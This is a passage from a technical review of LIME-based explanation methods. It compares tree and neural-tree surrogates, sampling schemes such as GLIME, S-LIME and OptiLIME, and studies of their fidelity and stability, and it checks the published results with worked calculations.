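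The margin can also be zero. If f = x₁ + x₂ and both features have the same range, the best split on either one explains 37.5% of the variance, so the tree's first split depends on the random sample. Tilia's scores would then rank one feature above the other by chance, whereas a linear surrogate without a penalty would give both a coefficient of 1 in every run. Trees are therefore steadier when one feature clearly dominates, but linear surrogates can be steadier when several features matter equally.

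### Reasons to distrust the near-perfect scores

Some of Tilia's other comparisons are hard to believe. BayLIME uses LIME's perturbations and differs only in its regression, so replacing that regression with a tree should make it identical to LIME with a tree. But on the first iris class, the two score 0.52 and 1.00. For DLIME, the R² values of the linear model and the tree differ by at most 0.01 in all 21 classes. Li and colleagues attribute such results to Bayesian priors and structured samples, which they say leave less room for a better surrogate. It seems more likely that the tree did not replace the regression in these two methods.

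DLIME also had a Jaccard distance between 0.51 and 0.69 in Tilia's experiments, although a deterministic method should score 0. Something other than the perturbations must have changed between runs. This may have been the black-box model, whose random seed Li and colleagues did not fix in one of their preliminary experiments. If so, these distances partly measure the effect of retraining.

A better fit also doesn't always identify the right features. On the book reviews, Li and colleagues checked how many of the classifier's globally important words each method found. When the classifier was a decision tree, LIME tied for the best result with a version of Tilia that combines ten runs, although LIME's R² was 53% and Tilia's was 99.9%.

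A comparison of trees with random forests as surrogates has a similar weakness. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (June 2026), explained four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They combined three surrogates (a tree, a forest and LIME's usual ridge regression) with five distributions for the random points, and ran each combination 30 times with 5,000 points. This design can separate the effects of the sampler and the surrogate, but they explained only three target instances.

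With three of the distributions, the tree's R² was about 1.000 for every classifier. The forest's was often above 0.90, and the ridge regression's fell as low as 0.047. But the paper mentions no limit on the tree's depth and no separate test points. An unlimited tree can keep splitting until each leaf contains a single point, so it would get an R² of 1 even on pure noise if it were scored on the points it was fitted to.

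The Jaccard similarity between its explanations from different runs ranged from 0.71, for a decision-tree classifier with normally distributed points, to 0.99, for a nearest-neighbour classifier with points from a Pareto distribution. At 0.71, the local tree reproduced the sampled outputs almost perfectly, yet the top ten features changed noticeably between runs.

### Abrupt changes and soft splits

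The usual objection to a single tree is that a small change in the data can alter its first split and therefore every split below it. Inputs on either side of a threshold can also get different explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, tried to fix this with a *neural decision tree*. They fit an ordinary tree to LIME's random points, convert it into a small neural network, and replace each hard threshold with a smooth curve, tanh(γ(x − α)), where α is the threshold and γ sets the steepness. They then adjust the network by gradient descent to match the black-box model more closely.

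They compared this surrogate with a linear model and an ordinary tree, using neural networks with four hidden layers as the black-box models. They measured robustness as the average cosine similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its two nearest neighbours.

| Dataset | R²: line | R²: tree | R²: neural tree | Robustness: line | Robustness: tree | Robustness: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
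| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

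The ordinary tree fits better than the linear model on six of the eight datasets, but much worse on diabetes and Ames housing. The linear model's high R² on those two datasets suggests that the neural network is nearly linear around most instances, and a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope. The neural tree fits best on every dataset except Ames housing.

The results only partly support the objection about abrupt changes. The ordinary tree is more robust than the line on five datasets and less robust on three, with the largest gap on diabetes. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each instance with up to ten neighbours, the tree's robustness fell faster than the line's, which they attribute to its hard splits. The measure may also overstate the robustness of trees. If the tree's explanations consist of importances, they have no negative entries, so even two very different explanations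 can have a fairly high cosine similarity. For example, importances of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have a similarity of 0.78.

With an ordinary tree, repeated runs on the same instance gave similar explanations, with an average similarity of at least 0.96 on every dataset. With a linear model, the average was at least 0.98. With the neural tree, it was lower on most datasets and fell to 0.82 on digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that this variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. But a user who runs the method once sees only one explanation.

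They also prove that a neural tree's gradient changes continuously with the input. The proof applies to a single fixed surrogate, but LIME draws new points and fits a new surrogate for every target instance, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two similar customers will receive similar explanations. In the experiments, the neural tree was less robust than the ordinary tree on three of the eight datasets.

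The gradient also depends on the steepness γ. Suppose we replace the step in our example with 1.5·(1 + tanh(γ(x₂ − 1))), which rises from 0 to 3 around x₂ = 1. At the target instance, where x₂ is 0.9, the slope is 1.5 for γ = 1, 6.3 for γ = 10 and practically 0 for γ = 100. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use γ = 1 throughout, although gradient descent can change the effective steepness. With γ = 1, the curve has completed 45% of its rise at the target, so the rule "x₂ is below 1" no longer describes how the surrogate reaches its prediction.

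## Making random sampling stable (S-LIME, GLIME and the exact limit)

Most of the tree methods keep LIME's random points. One advantage of these points is that they can go where there are no real data. In the DLIME example, an instance in a gap in the training data got a slope of 2, but the true slope is 9.8. Random points around the instance would give 9.8, apart from sampling noise. T-Explainer's two queries would also give 9.8, so synthetic points have this advantage whether or not they are random.

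The argument for randomness itself is that a fixed set of points can produce the same error on every run, as in the four-point design that attributed x₁·x₂ entirely to x₃. If we draw the corners at random instead, the coefficient of x₃ averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 0.1 with 100 queries and by 0.014 with 5,000. A user can estimate this error from a single run, using the regression's ordinary standard errors, and can halve it by making four times as many queries.

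### The values that LIME converges to

As the number of perturbations grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for the default tabular version. They assume that the model's output is bounded, that the target instance lies within the range of the training data, and that the regression has no penalty. (LIME's default penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 perturbations and a reasonably wide kernel.)

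Rearranging their formula for the limit shows that a feature's coefficient is the weighted average output over perturbations inside the target's bin for that feature, minus the weighted average output over perturbations outside it.

More sampling can't correct a fault in this limit. Suppose the model is linear with a slope of λ in some feature, the training data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the target instance is at 1. With four bins, the target's bin has a mean of 2.5 and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.3λ. With five bins, the target's bin has a mean of 0 and the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 however steep the slope. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to 0.

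### The exact answer for a rectangle

A decision tree's output is constant on each leaf, and each leaf is a rectangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, because every split cuts one feature at a threshold. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore work out the limit for a function that equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it.

Let d be the number of features and p the number of bins per feature, and suppose the rectangle fits inside one cell of LIME's grid. Let m be the number of features on which the target instance is outside the rectangle's bin. With a kernel width of w, define

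h = exp(−1/(2w²)) and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·h.

Here h is the factor by which a perturbation's weight falls for each feature outside the target's bin, and c is the average of that factor over all the bins. The coefficient of feature j is

I·h^m / (pc)^(d−1)

if the target shares the rectangle's bin on feature j, and

−I·h^(m−1) / ((p − 1)·(pc)^(d−1))

if it doesn't. I is the share of the cell's sampling probability that falls inside the rectangle.

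As an example, take two features that run from 0 to 4, each with four bins of width 1. The model outputs 1 if both features are below 1, and 0 otherwise, so the rectangle fills its cell and I = 1. The default kernel width of 0.75·√2 gives h = 0.641 and c = 0.731. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as √(0.75·d), which would change the results slightly.)

| Target instance | m | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
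|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| (0.5, 3.5) | 1 | 0.219 | −0.114 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 2 | −0.073 | −0.073 |

The second row is misleading. At (0.5, 3.5) the model outputs 0 whatever the value of x₁, but in LIME's explanation, having x₁ between 0 and 1 raises the prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg call such results artifacts. They arise because LIME computes its weights by counting bins and ignores distance, so an instance at (0.5, 1.5) gets the same explanation as one at (0.5, 3.5). The artifacts are less visible with many features, because a target instance then rarely lines up with a distant rectangle.

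To explain a whole tree, we multiply each leaf's coefficients by the leaf's output and add up the results. This works because the limit for a sum of functions is the sum of their limits. Garreau and von Luxburg did this for trees with three levels, and the results agreed with 100 runs of LIME. A random forest is an average of trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

For any tree-based model whose splits are accessible, software can therefore compute LIME's explanation exactly, without sampling random points or querying the model. For a boosted classifier, this works for the raw score but not the probability. A bank that runs LIME on its own random forest does not have to accept sampling noise, although the exact explanation would still contain the artifacts.

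### How fast sampling approaches the limit

For other models, LIME has to approximate the limit by sampling. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries. In the running example, going from 100 draws to 5,000 cut the standard deviation of a slope from about 1 to 0.15.

The proofs give far more pessimistic figures. Suppose a model has ten features and outputs between −1 and 1, and we want the coefficient vector to be within 0.1 of its limit with 95% probability. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem guarantees this only with more than 10²⁰ queries. Their experiments used 5,000 queries per run, and the averages over 100 runs matched the predicted coefficients.

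*GLIME* proves a similar bound for images with d superpixels. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, a sufficient number of samples is proportional to

d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/w²) · log(4d/δ) / ε².

The paper's appendix proves the bound with 2^(4d), but the theorem in the main text has 2^(8d). With 20 superpixels, 2^(4d) alone is about 10²⁴, but only about a million different masks exist. Trying every mask would therefore take about a million queries and leave no sampling error. The bound gives a number of samples that is enough, but the number needed may be much smaller.

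### Tiny weights and the penalty (GLIME)

GLIME generalises LIME and lets the user choose the distribution of the random points. Its main contribution is to explain why LIME can be so unstable on images.

With Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 0.25, a mask that hides m superpixels has a weight of exp(−16m), which is about 10⁻⁷ for one hidden superpixel and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for ten. If an image has 20 superpixels, only 2 in 100,000 random masks hide one or none. A typical run of 1,000 masks therefore has a total weight of less than 10⁻¹⁰.

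The tiny sample weights shrink the squared errors in LIME's regression almost to nothing but don't reduce its penalty on large coefficients, so the regression sets every coefficient close to 0. The ranking of the superpixels then depends mostly on whichever random mask hid the fewest superpixels.

Visani and colleagues found the same problem on a one-feature example and proposed dropping the penalty. They argue that penalties help with noisy data, whereas a black-box model's outputs have no noise. But *GLIME* reports that dropping the penalty improves stability only a little when the kernel is narrow, because the regression still has hardly any points with a usable weight.

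The cure is to put the weights into the sampling. Instead of drawing masks uniformly and then weighting them, GLIME draws each mask with a probability proportional to its weight. For on-off features, this means keeping each superpixel visible with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/w²)),

independently of the others. Every sample then counts equally, and the penalty is small compared with the errors. This version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same coefficients as LIME, and its sufficient sample size lacks the factor 2^(4d). Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is faster, so the experiments matter more.

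*GLIME* tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and measured the overlap of the top 20 superpixels with the Jaccard index. At a width of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while the GLIME versions were stable with 200 to 400. GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels, so it doesn't need a fill colour. The second column of this table comes from the formula above, and the other columns are the paper's results.

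| Kernel width or noise level | Chance that GLIME-Binomial hides a superpixel | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are suspicious. If an image has 50 superpixels and GLIME-Binomial draws 1,000 masks at a width of 0.25, only about one run in 180 would hide any superpixels. The other runs would send the same intact photograph to the classifier 1,000 times. In those runs, the regression would give every superpixel the same coefficient, which is perfectly repeatable but contains no information about the image. The code may differ from the formula, but at the three wider settings, where the samples vary, GLIME-Binomial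 is much less stable.

GLIME's explanation of the instability also depends on Euclidean distance. By default, LIME's image code measures distance by the angle between masks. An image with half its superpixels hidden then keeps about half the weight of the original, as we saw with MindfulLIME, and the total weight of 1,000 such masks easily exceeds the penalty. GLIME's explanation is correct for narrow kernels, but it doesn't explain why LIME's image explanations vary at the default settings.

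*GLIME* also reports a study in which ten people rated explanations from 1 to 5. When the classifier was right, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When it was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The second result is more useful, since a faithful explanation of a good classifier can still be counterintuitive. But feeling that one understands a mistake doesn't prove that the explanation is true.

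### When to stop sampling (S-LIME)

GLIME makes each sample more useful but doesn't determine how many to draw. S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME) sets this number during the run. It relies on the Lasso selecting features one at a time. At each step, the Lasso adds the feature most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain. If two features are almost equally correlated with that part, a new random sample may reverse their order.

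S-LIME tests whether the order would survive. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two highest correlations in a sample of n perturbations, and let s² be the variance of the difference between the quantities that they average. S-LIME accepts the first feature if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z·√(2s²/n),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because both the current sample and an imagined repeat contain noise. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many perturbations would make the same gap significant, draws the extra ones, and starts the selection again.

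We can check this on a small example from *S-LIME*. The model is x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent standard normal features. The paper reports that with 1,000 samples, about 20% of runs selected x₃ before x₂. When the Lasso chooses between these two, the expected gap is 0.05 and s is about 1.8, so the theoretical chance of a reversal is 19%, close to the reported rate. With 1,000 samples, the gap would have to exceed 0.13 to pass the test, so S-LIME requires about 7,000, which reduces the chance of a reversal to 1%.

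The next table gives the average Jaccard index over pairs of 20 runs. LIME used 1,000 perturbations in each case. The sepsis model is a recurrent neural network that takes 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features in total.

| Model (instances explained) | Method | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer (50) | LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
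| | S-LIME, up to 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer (1) | LIME | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| | S-LIME, up to 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis (1) | LIME | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| | S-LIME, up to 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large where LIME was worst. But S-LIME could use ten or a hundred times as many queries, so this comparison doesn't show whether it would beat LIME with the same number. Its advantage is that it makes extra queries only where the order of the features is in doubt.

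The limit on queries is necessary because two features can matter equally, and then no sample is large enough to rank them. When S-LIME reaches the limit, it runs once more without the test and returns the result. Reporting the tie would be more useful to the user. The test covers only the order in which features are selected, so the sizes of the coefficients can still vary.

### Choosing the kernel width (OptiLIME)

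S-LIME takes the kernel width as given, whereas OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, chooses it. In their one-feature example, a wider kernel made the explanation more stable but lowered the local R². The user therefore sets a target R², such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

OptiLIME turns this into a search for a maximum by giving each width a score. The score equals R² up to the target, and twice the target minus R² above it, so it peaks where R² equals the target. With a target of 0.9, a width with an R² of 0.97 scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.97 = 0.83. OptiLIME finds the peak by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the widths already tried to decide which to try next. It also reports two stability indices between 0 and 1. One measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other whether they give those features statistically equal coefficients.

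Visani and colleagues used OptiLIME to explain a boosted-tree model's predictions of the risk of death for two people. The model was trained on a health survey with 79 features. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 units for a 65-year-old, but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME needed a narrower kernel to reach an R² of 0.9 for the younger person, and both stability indices were low. They showed that this explanation was unstable, but OptiLIME did not stabilize it. The two explanations took 123 and 147 seconds because each required trying about 40 kernel widths.

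The method relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens, which doesn't always happen. In our running example, R² is 0.7 at three scales, where σ is about 0.03, 0.4 and 0.8. The slopes for x₂ at these scales are almost 0, 2.8 and 1.4. The folded curve has three equally high peaks, and the search could end at any of them. A target of 0.9 would avoid the ambiguity, but the neighbourhood would be so narrow that the explanation would leave out the step.

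### Sampling masks evenly (stratified LIME)

For images, the previous methods still miss part of the neighbourhood, because uniformly random masks nearly always hide about half of the superpixels. For each mask, Rashid and colleagues draw a number q uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then keep each of the k superpixels visible with probability q. Every number of visible superpixels from 0 to k is then equally likely, so the sample includes images close to the original.

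To avoid bias, they multiply the weight of a mask with i visible superpixels by

(k + 1) · C(k, i) / 2^k,

where C(k, i) is the number of such masks. This correction largely undoes the benefit. With 50 superpixels, a mask that hides ten gets a factor of 0.0005, while one that hides 25 gets 5.7. The images close to the original are in the sample, but they have almost no weight, and the coefficients converge to the same values as LIME's.

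On 150 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 masks each, stratified sampling produced a wider range of outputs, coefficients that differed more from one another, and a higher average R². Rashid and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of clearer explanations, and the highlighted areas in their heat maps do stay similar when the number of superpixels changes.

Overfitting could produce some of the same results. With 200 superpixels, the corrected weights are so uneven that 1,000 masks are equivalent to only about 125 equally weighted ones (ignoring the distance weights), which is fewer than the number of coefficients. Measuring agreement between runs would have helped to separate the two possibilities, but Rashid and colleagues did not do this. They mention giving every count of visible superpixels equal weight, but did not try it. That version seems more promising because it would converge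 to a different and more local explanation.

### Perturbations chosen to reduce uncertainty

Bayesian versions of LIME report each coefficient's uncertainty as a range of plausible values. They start from a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients before any queries, and update it with the black-box model's outputs. BayesLIME also chooses its queries by selecting points where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. BayLIME uses priors to make explanations more stable, but a strong prior makes repeated runs agree regardless of what the black-box model does.

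Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that BayesLIME ignores distance from the target instance when it selects points. Their method, EAGLE, draws a pool of random candidates near the target and queries those with the highest value of

π(z) · zᵀVz.

V describes the current uncertainty about the coefficients, so zᵀVz is the resulting uncertainty in the surrogate's prediction at the candidate z. π(z) is the usual distance weight. Chugh and colleagues prove that the candidate with the highest value is expected to provide the most information about the coefficients. EAGLE then updates V and repeats the process with a new pool.

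This is very close to the D-optimal designs of Green LIME. Adding a query z multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + π(z)·zᵀVz, so EAGLE builds a D-optimal design step by step. V depends on where the queries are and not on the model's outputs, so EAGLE would not concentrate queries around a jump after finding one. This also makes the randomness unnecessary. With a fixed starting set and candidate grid, EAGLE would be deterministic and still report its uncertainty.

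Each further query adds less information. For d features, Chugh and colleagues bound the total information gain after t queries by 2d·log(1 + t/d). With ten features, doubling the queries from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the bound only from 92 to 106. They report that EAGLE's explanations were more reproducible than those of Tilia, GLIME and BayesLIME on images and on tabular data such as COMPAS.

The reported uncertainty can itself be wrong. These methods treat the black-box model as a linear function plus noise, and they estimate the variance of the noise as

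(n₀σ₀² + s²) / (n₀ + N).

Here s² consists mainly of the weighted squared errors, N is the number of queries, and n₀ and σ₀² come from the prior. Every query adds 1 to N, however small its weight. With the tiny weights that *GLIME* describes, s² would be almost 0 while N was 1,000. Unless the prior was strong, the method would estimate every coefficient as 0, with almost no uncertainty.

### Variation as a warning

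A user who runs LIME twice and gets different explanations learns not to rely on either. A deterministic method returns the same explanation every time, so the user has no such warning, which is a serious problem if that explanation is wrong.

But variation between runs only measures noise from the random draw. In the running example with σ = 0.1 and 5,000 draws, LIME would report a slope of about 7.3 for x₂, give or take 0.3. That range is narrow even though the surrogate explains less than half of the variance. In the rectangle example, x₁'s coefficient of 0.219 is misleading, but the uncertainty about it shrinks towards 0 as the number of queries grows. A user who makes enough queries to get a stable explanation therefore no longer sees the variation between runs that could have warned them about it.

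A deterministic method can report its fit error instead, which is more useful in the running example. It must measure that error on points it didn't use for fitting, or it can get a perfect score and still be wrong at the target instance, as Green LIME's four-corner design does. Testing the surrogate on a few hundred separate points takes far fewer queries than LIME's default of 5,000.

When two features rise together, like a tumour's perimeter and area, very different pairs of coefficients can give a high R². The R² doesn't show that the coefficients are arbitrary, but their large standard errors would. DLIME could report standard errors too, because any regression with more rows than coefficients provides them, whether or not the rows are random.

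An explainer should therefore report both figures, and neither requires random sampling. They matter most when two features are tied. If the model is x₁ + x₂ and the explanation can include only one feature, LIME will select x₁ in some runs and x₂ in others. A deterministic method that breaks ties by column order will select x₁ every time. A customer whose loan depended equally on her income and her savings would then be told only about her income, if income came first.

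## Tests that compare neighbourhoods on the same task

Most comparisons come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods, and many of those papers changed the neighbourhood, the surrogate and the test points together. A few studies keep more of these factors constant. Others use DLIME and LIME only as baselines for a third method, so there was no reason to favour either.

### Four neighbourhoods for one ranking model

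Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues (2024), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, explained a model that ranks search results. It is a neural *generalised additive model* (GAM), which gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up their outputs:

f(d) = f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + … + f_M(d_M).

The contribution of feature j to the score of document d is exactly f_j(d_j), so the right answer is known for every document.

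They used a public Yahoo dataset, which they cut from 700 features to 100. They picked 20 queries at random and explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth for each. Four of their explainers fitted the same kind of surrogate and differed only in the neighbourhood:

- *Gaussian* sampling adds normally distributed noise to every feature.
- *SMOTE* creates points by interpolating between the target's nearest neighbours.
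- *Latin hypercube* sampling divides each feature's range into as many intervals as there are samples and draws one value from each interval, which spreads the points evenly.
- "DLIME" clusters a set of Latin hypercube samples and keeps the cluster nearest the target.

Zafar and Khan's DLIME clusters training rows, but the version in this study clusters random points, so its explanations can change from run to run. All four neighbourhoods the study compares are therefore random, and the study doesn't measure repeatability.

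Its main measure of fidelity starts from the share of an explanation's top k features that are also among the true top k. It plots this share against k and takes the area under the curve. These are the scores with 500 and 5,000 samples:

| Explainer | Second-ranked, 500 | Second-ranked, 5,000 | Tenth-ranked, 500 | Tenth-ranked, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
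| Gaussian | 2.36 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.31 |
| "DLIME" | 2.28 | 2.42 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| SMOTE | 2.05 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 2.13 |
| LIME's public code | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Random scores | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

A random ranking should cover about half of the maximum area. If the scores are proportional to that area, a perfect explanation would score about 3.9, so even the best result is only a little over a quarter of the way from a random score to a perfect one.

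The Latin hypercube and "DLIME" rows give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the clustering step. Clustering lowered the score in all ten combinations of rank and sample size, by 0.01 to 0.09. The loss was generally smaller with more samples, so clustering may lower the score mainly because it discards points. But each score is an average over only 20 documents and has no error bar, so differences of 0.02 could easily be noise.

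The much larger gap between these explainers and LIME's public code has several possible causes. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues changed the sampling, dropped LIME's bins and feature selection, and fitted the surrogate to yes-or-no labels for whether a perturbed document would outrank a chosen one. They attribute most of the gap to dropping the bins, which is plausible because the bins badly distort LIME's large-sample coefficients.

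The test also compares slopes with contributions, as Zafar and Khan's test of DLIME-Tree did. If f_j is flat at a value of 2 around a document, the feature contributes 2 to the score, but its correct local slope is 0. A perfect local regression would therefore lose points, which may be one reason the scores are so low.

A second measure, *rank-biased overlap*, gives more weight to the top of the list. The methods score almost the same on it. On tenth-ranked documents with 500 or 1,000 samples, random sampling tied for the best score.

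### Real rows and LIME's own perturbations

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) compared six ways of sampling on the Adult dataset of US census records. The black-box model was a random forest that predicted high incomes from six features, including age, occupation and marital status. Burger explained its predictions for 250 people, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data.

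The reference method was *joint sampling*. It finds the 150 training rows nearest the target instance and draws whole rows from them, with replacement, to build a neighbourhood of 1,500 points including the target. Every point therefore describes a real person. The method is still random, because how often each row appears depends on chance.

Burger drew a second random sample from the same rows to measure ordinary sampling variation. For three other versions, Burger shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all of them, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. The sixth version used LIME's own perturbations. All six used LIME's weights and ridge regression without bins, and Burger tested them on the same 50 held-out rows near each target.

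| Neighbourhood | Squared error on held-out rows | Absolute error at the target | Top feature differs from reference | Points flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling | 0.00642 | 0.043 | – | 4.20% |
| Joint sampling, second draw | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.23% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.81% |
| LIME's own perturbations | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.90% |

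On the held-out rows, LIME's surrogate was typically off by about 0.13 and the joint-sampling surrogate by 0.08. The last column comes from an anomaly detector that flags points far from their nearest neighbours in a separate set of real records. It flagged 10.10% of real held-out people, so a flag marks a point as unusual rather than impossible.

Burger warns that the comparison with LIME doesn't isolate a single cause, because LIME's perturbations are spread more widely, come from the whole population rather than the target's neighbours, and combine features independently. In the shuffled versions, breaking all the links between features raised the squared error by only 0.00014, about 1% of the gap between LIME and joint sampling. Unrealistic combinations therefore seem to explain little of LIME's extra error here, and the wider spread is a more likely cause. However, shuffling columns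 among 150 similar people is a much milder change than combining values from the whole population.

Shuffling also cut the error at the target by about a fifth. This may be because shuffled neighbours are rarely unusual and lack the correlations that make DLIME's real rows hard to learn from.

The test favours joint sampling because both the fitting points and the test points are real rows near the target. Burger acknowledges that using real rows suits explanations of the model's predictions for plausible people but may not suit questions about hypothetical changes.

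The random draw in joint sampling is unnecessary. Its 1,500 points are copies of at most 151 different rows. Using each of those rows once, with LIME's distance weights, would give almost the same explanation as averaging over repeated draws. This would take only about 150 queries and remove the variation between runs, which changed the top feature for 8% of people on the second draw. Burger didn't test this version.

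Zafar and Khan tested something close to it, a regression on the 50 nearest rows, and concluded that the regression was worse than DLIME. They scored it against one global set of coefficients, while Burger scored predictions near each target. A neighbourhood of nearby real rows can score badly or well depending on the measure, and Burger's measure is better for a local explanation.

Burger's other experiments also support resampling real rows. In the breast cancer data, tumour radius and perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. Adding independent noise to both put 66.4% of the points in sparse regions, while noise with the same correlation as the data put 11.7% there. But correlated noise can still create impossible inputs. On five numerical Adult features, both kinds of noise produced them about 73% of the time, mostly as negative capital gains or losses, while resampled rows produced none.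 Most people have zeros for both gains and losses, so symmetric noise makes at least one negative three times out of four.

### Run-to-run variation as a noise floor

If an explanation changes when we change the neighbourhood, the random draw may be responsible. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, uses LIME's own variation to check for this. Patel tests something different, whether rounding a person's age changes the explanation, but the same control would improve almost every comparison discussed so far.

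Patel trained a random forest on the Adult data and kept it fixed. He then replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. He explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people before and after binning, with 5,000 perturbations per LIME explanation.

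The *noise floor* is the median change in the coefficient for age between two LIME runs on the same unaltered input with different seeds. The ratios below are the median effect of binning divided by this floor. KernelSHAP also samples at random and has its own floor.

| Bins for age | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 3.23 | 59.43 |
| 5, equal width | 0.59 | 9.06 |
| 10, equal width | 0.06 | 3.43 |
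| 3, equal numbers | 1.15 | 17.02 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.10 | 2.38 |

LIME's change exceeded its floor in only two of the six conditions, and in only one after Patel rescaled each coefficient to its share of the total. Comparing a single LIME run before binning with a single run after it usually wouldn't have been enough to tell the effect from noise.

Binning can have an effect even when the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both explanations used the same perturbations and most of the sampling noise cancelled out. This let him measure an effect only 6% as large as the floor.

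LIME's usual quality score, local R², did not reflect the changes. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one where the coefficient for age moved by more than three times the floor.

The comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP is less informative because the two methods used different numbers of queries. LIME's coefficients varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. But KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 combinations of features against 40 background rows each, or 60,000 model evaluations, while LIME used 5,000. Twelve times as many queries would cut LIME's sampling noise by a factor of about 3.5, which could account for most of the difference. Patel acknowledges that he did not match the query counts.

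The ratio of a change to the noise floor doesn't work for deterministic methods, because their noise floor is zero and even a change in the sixth decimal place would make the ratio infinite. To compare T-Explainer with LIME, we should fix LIME's seed and compare the sizes of the changes directly. A more useful floor for DLIME would be how much its explanation changes when we retrain the model or leave out a few training rows.

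### DLIME as a baseline for other methods

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared their neural decision trees with ten other versions of LIME, including DLIME and GLIME. Their eight datasets and neural networks were the same for every method. These are averages over the datasets, with robustness measured on each instance's two nearest neighbours:

| Method | Repeatability | R² | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
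| LIME with a linear surrogate | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| GLIME | 0.994 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

DLIME scored 0.006 higher than LIME on repeatability but about 0.11 lower on robustness. It was less robust than LIME on all eight datasets, while its R² was higher on four and lower on four. GLIME, which samples at random, had a higher R² than DLIME on every dataset.

This is the broadest comparison of DLIME with random methods, but some of its details are doubtful. The paper defines fidelity on random perturbations around the target, but doesn't make clear whether every method was tested on the same ones. If DLIME was tested on these perturbations, some of them lay outside the cluster it was fitted on.

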